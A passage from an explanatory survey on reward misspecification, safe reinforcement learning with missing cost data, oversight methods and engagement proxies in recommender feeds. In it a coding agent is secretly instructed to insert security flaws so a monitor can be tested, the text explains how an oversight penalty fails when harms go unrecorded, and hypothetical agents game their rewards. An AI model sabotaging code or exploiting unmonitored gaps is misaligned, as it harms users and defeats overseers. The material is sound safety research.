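Theorem 1 depends on the budget, because cutting a neglected attribute always frees something to spend on a rewarded one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model the same problem in employment contracts, where an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to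 drill the basic skills on the test. Factory workers paid for each item they make may also let quality drop in order to work faster, or take less care of shared machines.

Suppose tests measure the teaching of basic skills perfectly and the teaching of higher-order thinking not at all. Let v₁ and v₂ be the value to the school of one more unit of effort on each. Let k be the effort the teacher withdraws from higher-order thinking for each extra unit spent on basic skills. If the teacher does some of both, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

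bonus per unit = v₁ − k·v₂.

If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If k is 2, the best bonus is −1, so the school should penalise high scores. k can also be negative, because teaching one thing may make it easier to teach the other. With k = −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, which is more than the measured work is worth by itself.

A video feed rewarded for late-night watch time competes with sleep, so its k is clearly positive. For coding agents, k may be close to zero or negative for some harms. Pan and colleagues found that inherited code that passed all the earlier tests caused no measurable disadvantage on the next task, so rewarding an agent for passing those tests may also protect later maintenance.

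In the extreme case, it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail cannot. If the job is worthless without any attention to detail, and the contractor can shift effort freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality draws all the effort away from the details. A fixed wage is better because the contractor will do some work without a bonus and is willing to divide it as asked. A system that learns only from reward does neither. A language model trained on human writing may come closer, since it can do part of a job before receiving any reward.

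Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend changing the job, by giving the unmeasured task to someone else or restricting what the agent may do. For example, if a coding agent has no permission to write outside its project folder, it cannot damage a user's other files to pass a test.

Even direct competition does not always cause a loss. Neth gives a case with the budget x + y ≤ 5, a true value of x + 2y and a reward of y. Moving one unit of budget from x to y subtracts 1 from the true value and adds 2, so the state with the highest reward also has the highest true value.

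### Objectives that are slightly wrong

A designer might respond by adding every known attribute to the reward with an estimated weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach when the attributes are bounded. A state is efficient if raising any attribute would mean lowering another. If the worst efficient state has a true value of η, then some reward that increases with every attribute will bring the true value down to η under strong enough optimisation, and no such reward can guarantee a worse result (Theorem 6.1).

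One example is a restaurant agent rewarded for meals served and customer satisfaction. If the reward weights the two badly, the agent might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the four-attribute feed, with floors of 0, the worst efficient state has one attribute at 10 and the rest at 0, for a total of 10. Badly chosen weights on all four attributes could therefore do more damage than leaving two of them out, which ended with a total of 14.1.

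Cross and colleagues also prove a more alarming result, Theorem 5.1, for a world with continuously varying states. They consider a test that requires the system's objective to match the true one, within a small tolerance, almost everywhere. However strict the test, some objective passes it and still leads to the worst possible state. They build one by adding a very thin spike to the true objective at its worst point, which gives that point the highest score. A strong enough optimiser finds the spike, but a test on randomly sampled states almost always misses it.

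Cross and colleagues call this construction "not particularly natural" and do not show how likely training is to produce such an objective. The theorem therefore does little to help a designer estimate the risk, though it shows that high average accuracy does not rule it out.

A more plausible error comes from rewarding steps towards a goal as if they were valuable in themselves. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse a world with three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the intermediate state gives −1 and the goal state gives a large reward M. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. From the intermediate state, the agent can stay or go on to the goal, which always leads back to the common state.

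Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.19 per step on average. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of +1. Under this faulty reward, staying there earns 1 per step, while repeatedly reaching the goal earns only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays there for good, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly mixing a state's own reward with the value of what it leads to has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

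They identify two warning signs: the system cannot return to the valuable outcome often, and it can remain at a step on the way there. In their hypothetical example, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It could repeat that exercise forever, because a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward. The theorem covers only the three-state world, but in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder and never went on to the key.

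The same three researchers later asked how much information a reward must contain to prevent disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the true reward always lies between −1 and 1, so harm is bounded. A very capable system that maximises a fixed reward based on outcomes can keep its expected true reward above a safety threshold v only if the fixed reward contains at least

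D(v, q)/p bits of information about the true one.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. The number q is slightly above the true reward that such a system would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. It grows as q approaches zero.

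With v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is easily achievable. Marklund and colleagues expect the real numbers to be far more extreme. They suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This assumption is often too pessimistic. The plant-watering agent, for example, applied what it had learned in one half of a room to the other half.

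In their model, the danger comes from the agent's competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages. Random changes would probably achieve nothing, but a very capable agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. There would be fewer outages, but a higher risk of a catastrophic blackout.

### Questions for a designer

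A designer can use these results to judge a particular omission by answering the following questions.

1. Can the system earn more reward by making the neglected thing worse? A feed can gain watch time by keeping people awake. A coding agent usually gains nothing by deleting a user's photographs, so that harm is more likely to be an accident, and training does not push it towards the floor.
2. What would stop the decline, and at what point? The limit may be physical, such as the number of hours in a night, or one the team has imposed, such as a file permission. The harm at that point gives C_max, the largest cost to allow for.
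3. Could any achievable reward make up for a harm of that size? If it could, omitting the cost may waste value without leaving people worse off than now.
4. How hard will the system optimise? More training and a wider choice of actions both bring it closer to the limit, so an omission that was harmless in a weak system needs another look after an upgrade.
5. Can the system keep collecting reward at an intermediate step without finishing the job?
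6. Would anyone notice the decline while there was still time to change the reward or stop the system?

Suppose a coding agent works on a copy of a project, cannot reach other files and earns reward only when the project passes a thorough set of tests. Leaving the cost of file deletion out of its reward is close to harmless, because the most the agent can destroy is the copy. A feed rewarded for teenagers' watch time is much closer to causing severe loss. Lost sleep directly increases its reward, watch time has no obvious limit short of exhaustion, and the feed may run for months before anyone connects it with the harm.

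## Buying occasional measurements of the cost

When measuring a harm costs money, a team can pay for a sample of measurements, such as a few hundred sleep diaries or a reviewer who reads some of a coding agent's sessions. Most methods for using such data come from safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to keep the harm they do within a limit. The field's standard methods are designed for many more measurements than such a team will have.

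### A limit on the cost

The field's basic model is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost c(s, a) for each state and action, and a limit d. The best policy is the one that solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d.

The designer now has to choose d instead of converting cost into points of reward. In the example of three feeds, the rewards are 10, 12 and 15 and the costs are 0, 1 and 9. If the company sets d at 2, the best policy shows feed C one time in eight and feed B otherwise. Its average cost is 2 and its average reward is 12.375, so its true value is 10.375, which is less than the 11 from showing only feed B. With d = 1, the best policy shows only feed B.

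The usual way to find such a policy is the method of Lagrange multipliers. The agent maximises reward − λ × cost, where λ is a price for each unit of cost. After each batch of experience, the training program changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − d)).

Suppose the limit d is 2, the step size is 0.05 and λ starts at 0. Feed C wins, and its cost of 9 is 7 above the limit, so λ rises to 0.35. Feed C still wins narrowly, and λ rises to 0.70. Then feed B wins. Its cost is 1 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.05 each round until it is back at 0.35 and feed C wins again. From then on, feed C appears in one round out of eight.

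If nobody measures the cost, the program reads a cost of 0 in every round. λ then never rises above 0, and feed C wins every time.

Many costs appear several steps after the action that caused them. To handle this, many methods train a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the total future cost Q_C(s, a) of an action. Training moves each estimate towards

c + γ × Q_C(next state, next action),

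the cost just recorded plus the discounted estimate for what follows. If every recorded c is zero, the estimates settle at zero too, and the critic rates a harmful action as no worse than any other.

Some work in this field concerns unobserved states rather than hidden costs. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots whose cost function is given but that have to infer an unknown friction or mass from how they move.

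### Sparse and missing cost data

Safety critics can work poorly even when the cost is recorded at every step. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) compared several critics on simulated robots in *Safe But Not Sorry*. In a task where a car drives to a goal among hazards, the average cost per episode was 5.36 for an agent with no safety constraint and 5.65 for one with a standard critic, a difference well within the reported spread. In a harder button-pressing task, the standard critic cut the cost from 10.30 to 4.04, but the reward fell from 7.51 to 2.48.

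Critics become less reliable when the cost signal is sparse or noisy. Raising all their cost estimates to compensate can make safe and dangerous actions harder to tell apart. Bethell and colleagues instead raised the estimates mainly where the critic was uncertain and the predicted cost was above average. In the button task, their agent earned slightly more reward than the unconstrained one and incurred a cost of 6.32.

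A harm that is missing from the data causes a worse failure. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost limit of 0. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. The agent uses a learned cost model whose training data contained no example of the harm. The model therefore predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the agent picks the unsafe one. Real cost measurements then raise λ every round, but λ multiplied by a predicted cost of 0 is still 0, so the agent keeps picking the unsafe action however large λ becomes. The measurements reveal the violation, but they cannot change the agent's choice until somebody uses them to correct the cost model.

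If the data contain no harmful examples, information about harm has to come from another source. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a description of the safety constraint in ordinary language, which could suit a harm that people can describe but have never recorded.

### Learning costs from a few labels

A reviewer rarely has time to score every step, but may be able to say when a recording first went wrong. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) turn one such label per unsafe episode into a cost for every step. They train a network to read an episode step by step and predict its final label, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The cost of a step is the change in the prediction. Suppose the predictions over four steps of an unsafe episode are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and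 0.9. The first three costs are 0.1, 0 and 0.5, and the last is 0.4, which is the change of 0.3 plus the 0.1 needed to bring the total to 1. Because the total equals the original label, the same policies satisfy the limit, but the critic learns from more informative costs.

On simulated highway driving and a robot arm, this cut violations by a factor of about five, with no statistically significant loss of reward. It was also more robust than the alternatives when the researchers shifted the labels by up to 15 steps or reversed a fifth of them. However, the labels came from automatic checks, such as whether the car had come within a set distance of another vehicle. The researchers also tried several cost limits and kept the policy with the fewest violations. A team would need further measurements of the cost to choose a policy this way.

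Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask an evaluator to mark each segment of a recording as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Every moment in the segment gets that label. A safe moment, such as braking before a crash, then counts as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. If the labels are correct and cover every state, the only errors are safe moments counted as unsafe, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

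The least demanding label is a single accept or reject for a whole recording, which doesn't identify where the problem is or how much harm is too much. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) uses such labels to estimate how much each step reduces the chance that the recording is still acceptable. A step that multiplies that chance by 0.5 has a cost of −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and a step that leaves the chance unchanged has a cost of 0.

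They tested the method on simulated robots, with labels generated from a true cost that was hidden from it. In all eight tasks of their main comparison, the method kept the average cost below the limit of 25, using about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled recordings per task. A standard Lagrangian method that was given the true cost at every step exceeded the limit in three tasks. The method of Chirra and colleagues exceeded it in one and used about 3,200 to 15,200 labels. But learning from accept-or-reject labels often meant less reward. In one running task, the reward was 21% lower than the Lagrangian method's.

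Low and colleagues also ran a small trial with human labels, in which a person judged whether a running robot fell within 150 steps. With only 100 labels per run, their method avoided falls more often than the alternatives. Falls are easy to see, but a reviewer cannot tell from a list of videos how tired the viewer was the next day.

For lost sleep, the label would have to come from the user, who could mark each night in a diary as acceptable or not. The methods above could then estimate which parts of an evening's viewing predict a bad night. The result would be a statistical association, not a cause, as Gelo and colleagues point out about their own method. People who cannot sleep may watch videos at 3 a.m., in which case the videos would predict a bad night without causing it. The company could check whether the videos are a cause by assigning different feeds at random.

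### What an audit is worth

A team also has to decide which measurements to make. Ideally it would label the recordings that have the highest expected value of information, but Chirra and colleagues note that finding them is computationally intractable. They instead have a recording labeled only if it contains enough states that the evaluator has not seen before. For a choice between a few options, however, the expected value of information takes only a short calculation.

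Take again the choice between feed B, worth 11, and feed C, worth 15 if harmless and 6 if harmful. If the company thinks that feed C's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 9, feed C is worth 10.5 on average, so without more information the company should show feed B. A perfect audit would reveal the cost. The company would show feed C if it was harmless and feed B if it was not, for an expected value of

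0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 11 = 13.

The company would get 13 points with the audit and 11 without it, so the audit is worth up to 2 points. If the points are per day and the decision will stand for 1,000 days, the audit is worth up to 2,000 points.

The value of a perfect audit depends on how likely the company thinks it is that feed C is harmless. If this probability is p, the audit is worth 4p when p is below 5/9 and 5(1 − p) when p is above 5/9.

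| Chance that feed C is harmless | Best choice without an audit | Value of a perfect audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Feed B | 0.4 |
| 50% | Feed B | 2.0 |
| 56% | Either | 2.2 |
| 90% | Feed C | 0.5 |

An audit has value only if some result would change the company's choice between the two feeds, and it is worth most when the two look about equally good. The company does not need to know p precisely, because an audit that costs 0.3 points is worth buying for any p between 7.5% and 94%.

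Real audits make mistakes. If an audit is right 80% of the time and p is 50%, a report that feed C is harmless raises the feed's expected value to 13.2. Averaged over both possible results, the company expects 12.1, so the audit is worth 1.1. At 60% accuracy it is worth only 0.2, and below about 56% it is worth nothing, because the company should show feed B regardless of the result.

Some audit attempts produce no answer. If only one attempt in 20 succeeds and a perfect answer is worth 2 points, each attempt is worth at most 0.1 points.

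### Asking a mentor

An audit detects harm after it has happened, which is too late if nobody can undo it. The alternative is for the agent to ask for help before it acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses an agent that can consult a mentor, meaning a trusted person or system that shows what it would do in the agent's current situation.

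In this model, the payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Even with a payoff of 0.999 on every step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is about 37%. The agent never observes a payoff, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

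The paper first shows that if the agent asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of steps T grows. Regret near 1 means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the range of possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent has asked about 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 dangerous actions. If each carries an average risk of 0.000025, which the model allows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

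The positive result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The agent then combines two rules:

- It keeps a set of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random moments, and gives more weight to the candidates that agree with the answers.
- It asks for help whenever the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action that the agent now proposes.

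Asking at random keeps the number of mistakes small, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each one is. Both the regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks approach zero as T grows.

This depends on an assumption called local generalisation. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′ when it is really in situation x, the resulting change in the payoff is at most

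L × distance(x, x′),

where L is a fixed number. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. The cacti in the plant-watering experiment would break this assumption if the agent's measure of distance put them close to the plants. Plaut and colleagues prove that without some such assumption, even a learnable mentor is not enough.

Because the algorithm never uses the payoffs, the same guarantee holds for every hidden cost that satisfies the assumption. The team doesn't have to measure or even list the harms, as long as the mentor avoids them. A mentor who has never thought about teenagers' sleep will recommend the feed that keeps them awake. The agent will learn to recommend it too, and its regret will still be zero.

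The 2024 model leaves out ordinary reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend it to an agent that must also earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. They illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent can learn which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice.

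With a mentor and local generalisation, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the fraction of steps on which it asks still approaches zero. The number of questions grows roughly like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. A description of a feed's user would probably need far more than 10 dimensions, so the mentor would have to answer on most steps. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut and colleagues say that it is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

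### Adjusting caution from recorded harm

If a system can make some mistakes, a team can instead adjust its caution according to how often it does harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this for a system that is already in use, without retraining it. At each step, the main agent gives each possible action a a utility score U(a). Several overseers, which can be smaller and cheaper models, score the same actions. The penalty Δ(a), adapted from an impact penalty called attainable utility preservation, is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for a safe baseline action. The system takes the action with the highest

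U(a) − λΔ(a),

so λ now measures caution. It then observes a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α).

Here α is the harm rate that the team will accept and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each full loss raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one step in 20 does harm, which is the target rate.

The method belongs to a family called conformal decision theory, which guarantees a long-run average without assuming anything about how situations arise. Suppose that at some level λ_safe, the penalty is large enough for the system to choose the baseline action every time. Above that level it does no harm, so λ starts to fall. This limits how far λ can rise, and therefore how much harm can accumulate. After t steps,

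average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1)/t,

where λ₀ is the starting value. If λ starts at 0 and λ_safe is 0.8, the bound after 100 steps is 14% for a target of 5%. It approaches 5% over longer runs.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which a player can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

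| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No caution (λ = 0) | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets. A target of 15% did not reduce the reward in the first game, but it reduced the reward by about a fifth in the second. A Claude model labelled the violations after every step, and the same labels determined which action was the baseline, so the baseline scores 0% by definition. The table would not include any harm that the labelling model missed.

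In a second experiment, the researchers secretly told a coding agent to insert a security flaw into about half of its most thorough patches. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a flawed patch 5.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% without oversight. The share of problems it solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%. λ could respond to each flawed patch because the researchers knew which patches they had asked the agent to sabotage. A company using such an agent would not have this information.

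### When no loss arrives

If nobody ever records the harm, every loss is recorded as zero. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, λ then falls by 0.005 at every step, from 1 to 0 in 200 steps. The system becomes less cautious while the recorded harm rate stays at 0%, within the target. In the basic form of the algorithm, λ keeps falling and reaches −1 after another 200 steps. A negative λ turns the penalty into a bonus for departing from the safe action. The version in the coding experiment prevents this by keeping λ at zero or above.

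Partial recording causes a milder form of the same problem. If only one harm in four is logged and the rest are recorded as zeros, λ settles when the recorded rate is 5%, but the true rate is 20%. If only one harm in 20 is logged, the system could do harm on every step and still meet its target.

Overman and Bayati also analyse losses that are noisy or arrive late. Random errors that average out to zero matter less over time, but errors that consistently understate the harm can leave a lasting gap between the target and the true rate. A delay of up to D steps adds at most D/t to the bound after t steps, but there is no such limit if the loss never arrives. For a system that makes one decision a day and learns of loan defaults 180 days later, the delay can still add about 5 percentage points to the bound after ten years.

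A team can avoid the false zeros by auditing a random sample of steps and leaving λ unchanged on the others. Because the sample is random, the harm rate on the audited steps estimates the rate on the rest. If the team audits one step in 20, λ takes about 4,000 steps to fall from 1 to 0, and it rises just as slowly after real harm. Overman and Bayati warn that a method for controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare disasters, and that asking a mentor beforehand makes more sense for those. If no audit could reveal the harm, the team should fix λ at a level based on the largest cost it considers possible.

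## Choosing a measurable substitute: evidence from recommender systems and chatbots

It would be too expensive for a company to collect sleep diaries or ask trusted mentors about every video a feed shows. The company may instead train the feed on a cost proxy, a quantity it can record for most users and subtract from the reward in place of the hidden cost. Typical proxies are survey answers, complaint rates and hours of use after midnight.

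### What a cost proxy has to do

If S is the proxy and w is its weight, the system maximises R − wS, while the designer really wants R − C. The two lead to similar choices only under three conditions:

- The proxy responds to the same causes as the harm. If replacing feed B with feed C costs users more sleep, S has to rise too.
- It keeps doing so after training has pushed it down.
- Its weight has a justification from outside the reward data.

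A correlation between S and C is not enough for the first condition. Medical researchers learned this from surrogate outcomes, measurements that stand in for an outcome too slow or rare to wait for. Doctors knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports a trial of two such drugs in 1,498 patients whose irregular beats had responded to treatment. Although the drugs improved the surrogate, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died after ten months on average, more than twice the death rate in the placebo group (26 of 743).

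Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict test. Once we know the surrogate, the treatment should give no further information about the real outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

For a survey that asks users whether they regret their evening's viewing, this means users who give the same answer have lost the same amount of sleep on average, whichever feed they used. A company can check this only by measuring sleep under each feed, since it could hold for feeds A and B but not for feed C.

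VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates*, explains how a surrogate can improve while the real outcome gets worse. Applied to a feed, there are three ways:

- The feed affects sleep by a route that the survey misses. A friendly closing message might make users feel better about their evening while autoplay keeps them up later.
- Something else causes both the proxy and the harm. Anxious users may complain more and also sleep worse, so a change that reduces complaints need not improve anyone's sleep.
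- The proxy improves for some people while the harm grows for others. Suppose regret falls by 1 point for 90 adults who were sleeping well anyway, and rises by 2 points for 10 teenagers who each lose an hour of sleep. Average regret falls by 0.7 points, although the group as a whole sleeps ten hours less.

A drug trial tests one treatment, whereas training a recommender system involves testing a huge number of policies and keeping whichever scores best on the proxy. Training is therefore much more likely than a trial to find a policy that scores well but causes harm.

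### Choosing the weight

Suppose the regret survey gives scores of 0, 1 and 3 for feeds A, B and C. Their rewards are still 10, 12 and 15 and their true costs 0, 1 and 9, so feed B is the best choice. If we use the survey score, multiplied by a weight w, in place of the true cost, the feeds score 10, 12 − w and 15 − 3w. Feed B scores highest only if w is between 1.5 and 2.

| Weight | Feed A | Feed B | Feed C | Choice |
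|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | C |
| 1.75 | 10 | 10.25 | 9.75 | B |
| 2.8 | 10 | 9.2 | 6.6 | A |

The reward data cannot reveal this range, since a harmless feed C, for which the best weight is zero, would earn the same rewards.

Measuring the true cost helps, but the company can still fit the wrong formula to it. If the company audited all three feeds and fitted a straight line through zero to the results, the best-fitting weight would be 2.8, and the company would choose feed A. The line fits badly because the harm grows faster than the survey answers do. Squaring the answers gives the true costs of 0, 1 and 9. With three feeds, the company could use the audited costs directly, but a recommender that chooses among millions of possible feeds needs a formula, so the shape of the formula matters as much as the weight.

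In this example, setting the weight too low is worse than setting it too high. A weight that is too low leads the company to show feed C, which loses 5 points of true value compared with feed B, while one that is too high leads it to show feed A, which loses only 1. A company that is unsure of the right weight should therefore choose a high one here.

Even with a good weight on regret, inaccurate answers can lead to the wrong choice of feed. At a weight of 1.75, feed B beats feed A by only 0.25 points, so overstating B's average regret by 0.15 would make A look better. If individual answers typically differ from their feed's average by 1 point, about 400 answers per feed would reduce the typical error of each average to 0.05.

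Sometimes another field already has a weight for the side effect. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) considers apps that suggest places to visit. Engagement data indicate how much people like a restaurant but contain little about the cost of getting there. Transport economists have long estimated how much people value their time, so the recommender can convert travel time into a cost and subtract it. Uğurel and Yabe propose making a suggestion only if the chance that its benefit exceeds its cost is high enough. If a visit is worth 10 points to the user, with a standard deviation of 4, and the trip costs 8, that chance is about 69%, assuming a normal distribution. A system that required 80% would suggest somewhere closer or make no suggestion. They tested this only in a simulation. Economists also have no comparable estimate for the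 cost of a teenager's regret or lost sleep.

A correct weight can also fail once the system starts to optimise the proxy. A hypothetical feed D has a reward of 16 and a true cost of 12. It keeps people watching until they are too tired to answer the survey, so the answers come mostly from people who left early, and average reported regret is only 0.5. With a weight of 1.75, feed D scores about 15.1 and beats all the others, although its true value is 4.

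### Asking readers what they want to see

One way to rely less on engagement is to ask people which posts they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared engagement with users' stated preferences on Twitter (now X). They collected posts from the timelines of 806 users in February 2023. Each user rated about ten posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and about ten of the most recent posts from accounts they followed.

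Political posts chosen by the engagement ranking were more likely than those in the chronological timeline to express anger (62% versus 52%) and hostility to the other political side (46% versus 38%). Readers slightly preferred the ranking's posts overall, but they did not prefer its political posts, which also made them feel worse about their political opponents. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what readers wanted in general but a poor one for political posts.

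The researchers then ranked the same posts by whether each reader had said they wanted to see posts like them. This selection contained less anger and less hostility to the other side, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, in which people mostly see views from their own side. Stated preference therefore cannot serve as a proxy for every harm. The ranking was also hypothetical, and nobody used it long enough to show whether people would answer differently, or write different posts, if the answers determined what everyone saw.

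A second experiment used a more specific proxy and measured the harm separately. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For ten days, a browser extension moved these posts down the treatment group's feeds in one trial and up in the other. The control groups' feeds kept their usual order.

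The researchers asked participants how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing less of this content made them about 2 points warmer, and seeing more made them about 2 points colder. In the United States, a change of that size normally takes about three years. The language model's labels therefore meet the first condition, because changing what they measure changes the harm. The ten-day experiment was too short to test the second condition, since writers had no reason to look for hostile wording that the model would miss. It also didn't establish what weight the labels should get, so a company would still have to decide how many minutes of watch time to give up for 2 points of warmth.

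### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Facebook changed its main feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", reasoning that conversations with friends and family are better for people than passive viewing. It said it expected people to spend less time on the site. The company used comments, reactions and reshares as a proxy for the benefit to users.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, used internal documents to describe the scoring. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Facebook's researchers later warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they were posting more negative content because it now reached more people.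 One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%.

Comments may well have been a sign of friendly conversation before the change. Once comments increased a post's reach, publishers had a reason to start arguments, and an angry comment could earn as many points as a kind one. The proxy stopped measuring what it had measured, partly because people outside the company adapted to it.

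Facebook also changed the weights for reasons unrelated to any estimate of harm or benefit in the original data. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* that Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction from five likes to four in 2018, then to one and a half, and then to zero in September 2020. After the last cut, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall. For this term at least, the original weight had caused harm without producing the engagement that might have justified it.

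Most of this evidence comes from internal memos and the accounts of political parties. There is no public comparison with users who kept the old feed, so we cannot say how much of the anger the 2018 change caused.

### Removing the ranking altogether

Large experiments during the 2020 US election included control groups. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments run with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The researchers randomly assigned 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users to either a chronological feed or the usual ranking for three months.

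People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both apps. On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content but roughly two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on users' political polarisation or political knowledge. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. Cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third again had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

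These results bear on whether exposure to incivility is a good cost proxy. The chronological feed greatly reduced that exposure, but the attitudes it was expected to harm did not change. However, the feed changed several things at once, and the benefit of fewer insults may have offset the harm of more misinformation. The 2025 experiment changed the position of one type of post and did find an effect, although on a different platform and during a different election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?*, add that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election. The control groups therefore saw less untrustworthy news than usual, which limits what the comparison can show about the feed at other times.

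A null result for political attitudes also says nothing about sleep. Each harm needs its own evidence.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign to reduce late-night viewing on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The campaign ran for eight days in April and May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, most under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

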